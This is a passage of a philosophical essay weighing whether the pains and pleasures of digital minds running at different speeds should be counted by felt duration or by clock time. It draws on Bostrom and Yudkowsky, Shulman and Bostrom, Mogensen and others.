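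Even if waiting time contains no experience, that reasoning doesn't cover faster hardware. In the last row of the table, an older chip takes a microsecond to settle and spends 300 seconds changing. Replacing it with the chip in the first row cuts the time spent changing to 0.3 seconds. That reduction comes from faster signals, so there is no extra waiting to discount. Analog chips such as those in BrainScaleS-2 have no ticks to wait for either, so speeding up their neuron circuits also makes the changes quicker.

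The runs in the second and fourth rows have the same execution speed and both last ten minutes, but by this measure one contains a thousand times as much pain as the other, only because its circuits settle more slowly. A defender of the same-amount claim can't accept that, since both runs pass through the same states. The idle-time argument therefore supports the claim only when the chip stays the same.

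Simone's case seems to meet that condition, because the engineers change only the clock speed. The fastest run takes less than an hour, so no run on the same hardware can spend more than an hour changing state. The simulated lives therefore contain equal amounts of experience, but the inference was also meant to make them equal to the life of the original Simone, whose experiences filled decades. Someone who counts only active clock time must say that she had far more experience than any of her copies, unless her neurons also spent nearly all of those decades doing nothing relevant to experience.

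## Counting the time of pains and pleasures at different speeds

Anyone who adds up the welfare of digital minds has to multiply how bad each pain is by how long it lasts, so they have to choose between felt duration and clock time. On hardware a million times faster than the ordinary machine, the ten-minute headache takes 0.6 milliseconds, but if the same-character claim is true, it still feels ten minutes long. It is then as bad as the original if they use felt duration, but only a millionth as bad if they use clock time. Using clock time therefore implies that operators could remove almost all of the headache's badness by running the mind on faster hardware.

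The comparison changes if the operators fill an hour with headaches. They restart the program from the same state each time, so the person never remembers an earlier headache. An hour fits six headaches at ordinary speed and six million at the higher speed. The table uses one ordinary headache as the unit and assumes that every repetition adds to the total.

| What the operators run | Clock time | Badness by felt duration | Badness by clock time |
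|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary headache | 10 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| One fast headache | 0.6 milliseconds | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Ordinary headaches for an hour | 1 hour | 6 | 6 |
| Fast headaches for an hour | 1 hour | 6,000,000 | 6 |

The fast headaches add up to about 114 years of felt pain, which one computer could produce in about an hour. Someone who counts pain by clock time has to say that this is no worse than six ordinary headaches. They also have to say that a headache run at one step per century, which lasts 600 million years, is about 30 trillion times as bad as the original, although the person has exactly the same thoughts.

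### An upload's prison sentence

Suppose a court sentences an upload to four years in prison, and the upload runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. Four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years for the upload, and four subjective years would pass in about 35 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a case like this to introduce their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. They propose that where the duration of an experience has basic ethical significance, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts."

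Because the principle covers only durations of "basic" significance, whether it applies to the prison sentence depends on the sentence's purpose. If the court wants the upload to suffer a certain amount of punishment, the right measure seems to be the time the upload experiences. If the court wants to keep the upload away from its victims while they recover, what matters is how much time the victims have, and the principle doesn't apply. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't discuss the purposes of the sentence.

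They also ask whether it is more urgent to help a fast AI in pain than a human in pain. Each second of delay adds a second to the human's pain. If the AI runs a million times faster, the same delay adds about eleven and a half days to its pain, as the AI feels it. On their principle, a rescuer who can't help both at once should help the AI first, if the two pains are equally intense and would continue without help.

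Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why ethics needs some principle here, but not why it should be this one. They point out that subjective time hardly varies between humans, so familiar moral norms never had to specify which kind of duration counts. Those norms can be extended to digital minds with a rule against discriminating between silicon and neurons. Such a rule requires us to take an upload's pain as seriously as a human's, but doesn't specify how to measure the pain's duration.

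Desires may need separate treatment. *Desire, time and ethical weight* (Bostrom 2006) had already proposed measuring a desire's duration in subjective time. In the online exchange about Mogensen's paper, St. Jules imagined two people who live nearly identical lives over the same years and want the same things, such as marriage, children and less suffering in the world, but one has twice the subjective rate of the other. St. Jules thought this would make little difference to how much it matters that their desires are fulfilled, because the desires are about the world and not about their experience of it. Someone could therefore count pains by felt duration without doing the same for desires.

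### Buying more life with faster hardware

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use subjective time to argue that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which benefit from resources far more efficiently than humans do. Speed is one of several routes to this, along with cheap copying and more intense pleasures. They expect that, with enough hardware, humanlike digital minds will think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. Citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, they write that if a mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, subjective time seems the correct measure of what it gains from a longer life.

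A digital mind can pay for faster hardware and live through more in a year, which even a rich human can't do. Shulman and Bostrom expect the time a mind experiences to grow almost in proportion to spending at low speeds, but each further increase costs more as the hardware approaches its limits. They add that the benefits can go to minds that already exist. This matters to people who think we have much more reason to make existing individuals better off than to create new ones.

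The advice changes if clock time is the right measure. Suppose a year's budget can run either one happy mind at a thousand times ordinary speed or a thousand happy minds at ordinary speed. Either way, the budget buys a thousand years of felt happiness. Measured by clock time, though, the fast mind has one year of happiness and the thousand minds have a thousand years between them. The operators could raise the clock-time total further by running a million minds at a thousandth of ordinary speed. Each would live through less than nine hours' worth of thoughts and feelings but count as a full year of happiness. Until storing so many minds cost too much, the best use of a processor would be to run happy minds as slowly as possible, which few people would want to spend money on.

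### Two arguments for felt duration

Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) gives an argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky left out. Vacchablogga compares five minutes of pain with ten minutes of the same pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast. The main premise is that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if they feel exactly the same. Vacchablogga argues that the two pains do feel exactly the same, because that is what it means for time to seem to pass at a given rate, and concludes that they are equally bad.

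The post offers a possible explanation for why the ten-minute pain still seems worse. We can describe it as ten one-minute pains and the other as five, and ten pains sound worse than five. But more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here time seems to pass at different rates.

That is a fair reply to the argument from counting minutes, but the post's own argument has a similar gap. The uniform two-second pain seems worse than the uniform one-second pain, even though they are exactly alike at every matching moment. So "what it is like" has to include how long the whole pain feels as well as the character of each moment. The argument then depends on what felt length is, which the post doesn't explain.

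Jason Schukraft, who studied animals' experience of time for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the duration of pain with its intensity. The same electric shock may hurt one animal more than another, and what matters morally is how much it hurts, not the strength of the current. Perhaps duration should work the same way. Mogensen (2024), in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience*, replies with the example of a hand on a hot stove. The strength of the shock corresponds to how long the hand stays on the stove, and how much the shock hurts corresponds to how long the burning sensation lasts afterwards. We should care about how long the sensation lasts, but we can measure that with an ordinary clock. He argues that caring about how long it seems to last would be like caring about how intense a pain seems instead of how intense it is, and he doubts that this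 distinction makes sense.

The choice of measure would also affect how we count ordinary human pleasures and pains. Time tends to drag when people are in pain and to pass quickly when they are enjoying themselves. Vacchablogga concludes that felt duration supports pessimism, since it lengthens the bad parts of life and shortens the good ones. Mogensen notes that this difference would also explain why some philosophers think an hour of intense suffering outweighs an hour of equally intense happiness. If they measure the hours by the clock, the suffering would usually feel longer.

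### If felt duration is the speed of thought

Mogensen's main argument against the importance of felt duration is that it stops seeming important once someone explains what it is. On the Arstila and Phillips account, an event feels long when a person's thoughts run fast relative to it. Suppose two people have equally intense pains for ten seconds of clock time, but one has racing thoughts that make the pain seem to last minutes. Mogensen thinks that person's pain is no worse just because more thoughts, memories and images went by during it. He sees no reason to care about the speed of those thoughts unless one already believes that felt duration matters and consists in this relative speed.

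He accepts that thoughts can make pain worse in other ways. People may feel a pain more strongly if they pay attention to it, expect it to increase or imagine the worst. But these effects change the pain's intensity, and he is asking about its duration with intensity held fixed.

A critic could object that a description of pain as a pattern of firing neurons doesn't sound important either, yet nobody concludes that pain is unimportant. Mogensen replies that philosophers disagree about whether pain is just neural activity, and that we know from our own experience why pain matters but have no such clear acquaintance with felt duration. The speed-of-thought account also describes felt duration in terms familiar from introspection, so he thinks our indifference to it under that description deserves more trust than our vague sense that it matters.

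Bostrom and Yudkowsky could agree with Mogensen about racing thoughts. They don't count a stimulant user's racing thoughts as a change in the subjective rate of time. Speeding up the headache is different because it speeds up all of the mind's computations, including those that produce the pain. One can think that extra thoughts alongside a pain don't make it worse, and also that running the entire mind faster doesn't make the pain less bad. Mogensen's example counts against Arstila and Phillips's version of felt duration as a measure of welfare, but a defender of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version would still need to explain why the amount of processing matters.

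*The Subject in Subjective Time* makes the related reply that when we imagine thinking faster, we imagine an ordinary racing mind. If someone sped up our thoughts one by one, at some point the experience would change from racing thoughts to a world in slow motion. The thesis suggests that the thoughts responsible for this change belong to the person who has the pain and don't merely accompany it. This helps explain why Mogensen's example might mislead us. It is less clear how the reply applies to the simulated room, where the surroundings also speed up and the world never appears in slow motion.

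Adding up welfare across different kinds of mind is also difficult in practice, because nobody has a natural unit for how much thinking each one does. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The problem doesn't arise for the two headaches, because they occur in runs of the same program, but it would for a total that included humans, birds and digital minds.

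### If felt duration is a number of frames

Besides the study of shifted lines, a visual illusion also provides evidence that experience comes in separate frames, like a film. People looking directly at a spinning disc under steady light can see it turn backwards, as wheels sometimes do in films. A camera produces this illusion by recording the wheel at intervals, so perhaps vision takes in information at intervals too. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed in the nineteenth century that the rate of such frames sets our basic standard for measuring time. In the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme's modern version, each frame feels like one unit of duration, and an event feels longer the more frames a person's experience of it contains.

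The slow and fast headaches contain the same number of frames, so on this theory they feel equally long. But Mogensen asks why the number of frames should affect how bad a pain is. He doesn't think we can treat the frame as the basic unit of pain, because continuous minds seem possible and would have no sensible number of frames. He considers two other reasons why the number might matter.

One argument that more frames make a pain worse is that a faster frame rate lets a person feel finer changes in it. Some philosophers think badness rises more steeply than intensity, so that a brief severe pain followed by a mild one is worse than a steady pain at their average. Suppose badness is the square of intensity. A pain that alternates between 2 and 8 in successive frames then has a badness of 4 + 64 = 68 for each pair. If a slower mind blurred the two into a steady 5, the badness would be 25 +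 25 = 50. Mogensen calls the assumption that slower minds average pain in this way pure conjecture. And a steady pain would be no worse at a higher frame rate, so the argument can't show that more frames are worse in general.

The other possible reason is that there are gaps between the frames. Suppose each burst of pain, or percept, lasts *x* milliseconds and is followed by *y* milliseconds of unconsciousness. Pain then fills *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. If the percepts come closer together without getting shorter, more of each minute contains pain, but the most they can fill is the whole minute. Closer packing can therefore multiply the pain by at most

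(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

If percepts last 40 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 10, a minute normally contains 1,200 percepts, which fill 48 seconds. With no gaps, it contains 1,500, which fill all 60 seconds, so the limit is 1.25 times the normal amount.

For a pain to become a million times worse in this way, percepts would have to fill only a millionth of an ordinary person's waking life. In a cycle of 50 milliseconds, each percept would last 50 nanoseconds, far less than a nerve impulse. Mogensen doesn't claim to know the real values of *x* and *y*, but he takes the limit as a reason to doubt that a fast digital mind's pain could be millions of times worse than a human's over the same clock time.

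Even a factor of 1.25 is too high for the simulated headache. Mogensen's calculation assumes that percepts keep their length while the gaps shrink, and he says he knows of no reason to believe this. Running the whole program a million times faster shrinks both by the same factor. Percepts of 40 nanoseconds with gaps of 10 nanoseconds still fill four fifths of the time, so an hour of headaches contains 48 minutes of pain at either speed.

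Mogensen's most important point about the gaps is that they don't support felt duration. On this account, a higher frame rate makes a pain worse because the pain fills more clock time.

### Percepts with no length

St. Jules saw a way around the limit, and *The Subject in Subjective Time* also reports it. If percepts are instantaneous, they have no durations to add up, so the natural way to compare two pains is to count their percepts. A minute could contain any number of them. If each headache contains 12,000 percepts, the hour of ordinary headaches contains 72,000 and the hour of fast ones contains 72 billion. That is a million times as many, which matches the ratio of their felt durations.

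If percepts are instantaneous, measuring them by the clock gives a total of zero for every pain, however terrible. That is plainly wrong, so we would have a good reason to count percepts instead. But there is little reason to think percepts are instantaneous. The brain events that might produce them, such as nerve impulses, take time. The thesis adds that if sight and pain each came in instantaneous flashes and nothing synchronized them, a person would almost never see something and feel pain at the same moment.

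### Weighting each moment by speed

*The Subject in Subjective Time* proposes a formula for adding up welfare by subjective time. The usual method is to add up how good or bad each moment of clock time is, written ∫E(t)dt. The thesis associates this with a "container view", on which people are places where welfare occurs. It prefers a "subject view", on which welfare matters because it happens to someone. We should then measure how much of the subject's mental life each experience happens to. If T(t) is how far that mental life has advanced by clock time t, its speed is T′(t), and the total becomes

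∫E(t)T′(t)dt.

Suppose the headache has a constant intensity of 1. At ordinary speed, T′ is 1, and the total over 600 seconds is 600. At the higher speed, T′ is a million, and the total over 0.0006 seconds is again 600.

The result depends on measuring T′ against the laboratory clock. Elsewhere the thesis describes subjective time as the rate of thought relative to what a person perceives. In the closed room that ratio is the same at every speed, so T′ would be 1 in both runs and the fast headache would count for only 0.0006. The thesis's result follows only if T′ is the speed of the whole mind, which is the measure Bostrom and Yudkowsky use.

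The thesis supports the formula by comparing experience to other things we measure in a brain. If a brain processes a certain number of hormone molecules and then repeats the same activity twice as fast, we say that it processed the same amount in half the time, even though each molecule was there for half as long. The thesis suggests that experience could be measured in the same way.

The comparison shows that counting by subjective time is coherent, but we sometimes count by objective time instead. A delivery company charges for each box it carries, while a warehouse charges for each day it keeps a box. The two sides disagree about whether a pain is more like a delivery or like storage. Mogensen has also questioned whether the subject should be identified with a person's thoughts. People may be their feelings at least as much as their thoughts, in which case the speed of thought has no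 obvious role. The thesis lists this as a serious problem, along with several others, including whether a static mental state that lasts for some time would be a counterexample.

The author's conviction seems to come mostly from particular cases. The author would not trade one second of agony for half a second of the same agony that felt like a million years. Measured by clock time, the trade halves the pain, yet it is hard to imagine anyone accepting it. Mogensen would say the choice seems obvious only because we haven't asked what it means for half a second to feel like a million years.

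### Giving some weight to both measures

Mogensen describes his paper as a challenge to those who think felt duration matters, and tries to shift the burden of proof onto them. But he gives no positive argument for using clock time instead, so his objections don't show that the fast headache is only a millionth as bad. Clock time needs its own defence, even if it seems like the natural default, because it has odd implications for very slow minds.

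Most people who examine these arguments will probably remain unsure. Schukraft gave a 70 percent chance that animals' rates of subjective experience differ in a morally relevant way. Mogensen gives 10 to 30 percent, mainly because he doubts that such differences would matter. He concludes that we should give much less weight to fast digital minds. For animals, the possible difference in weight is fairly small. Tomasik quotes theoretical estimates that a mouse's neurons fire 6.18 times a second on average and a human's 1.68, which would give the mouse at most 3.7 times the weight if firing rate were the right guide. For digital minds the factor could be a million, so even a small chance that felt duration matters could greatly affect the total.

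Averaging across the two measures doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because the result depends on which headache is used as the unit. Suppose someone gives felt duration a 20 percent chance of being the right measure and clock time an 80 percent chance. If the ordinary headache is the unit, the fast one counts as 1 by felt duration and a millionth by clock time. The average is about 0.2, so the fast headache is about a fifth as bad as the ordinary one. If the fast headache is the unit, the ordinary one counts as 1 by felt duration and a million by clock time. The average is about 800,000, so the fast headache is about one 800,000th as bad. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, and nothing in the example favours either headache as the unit.
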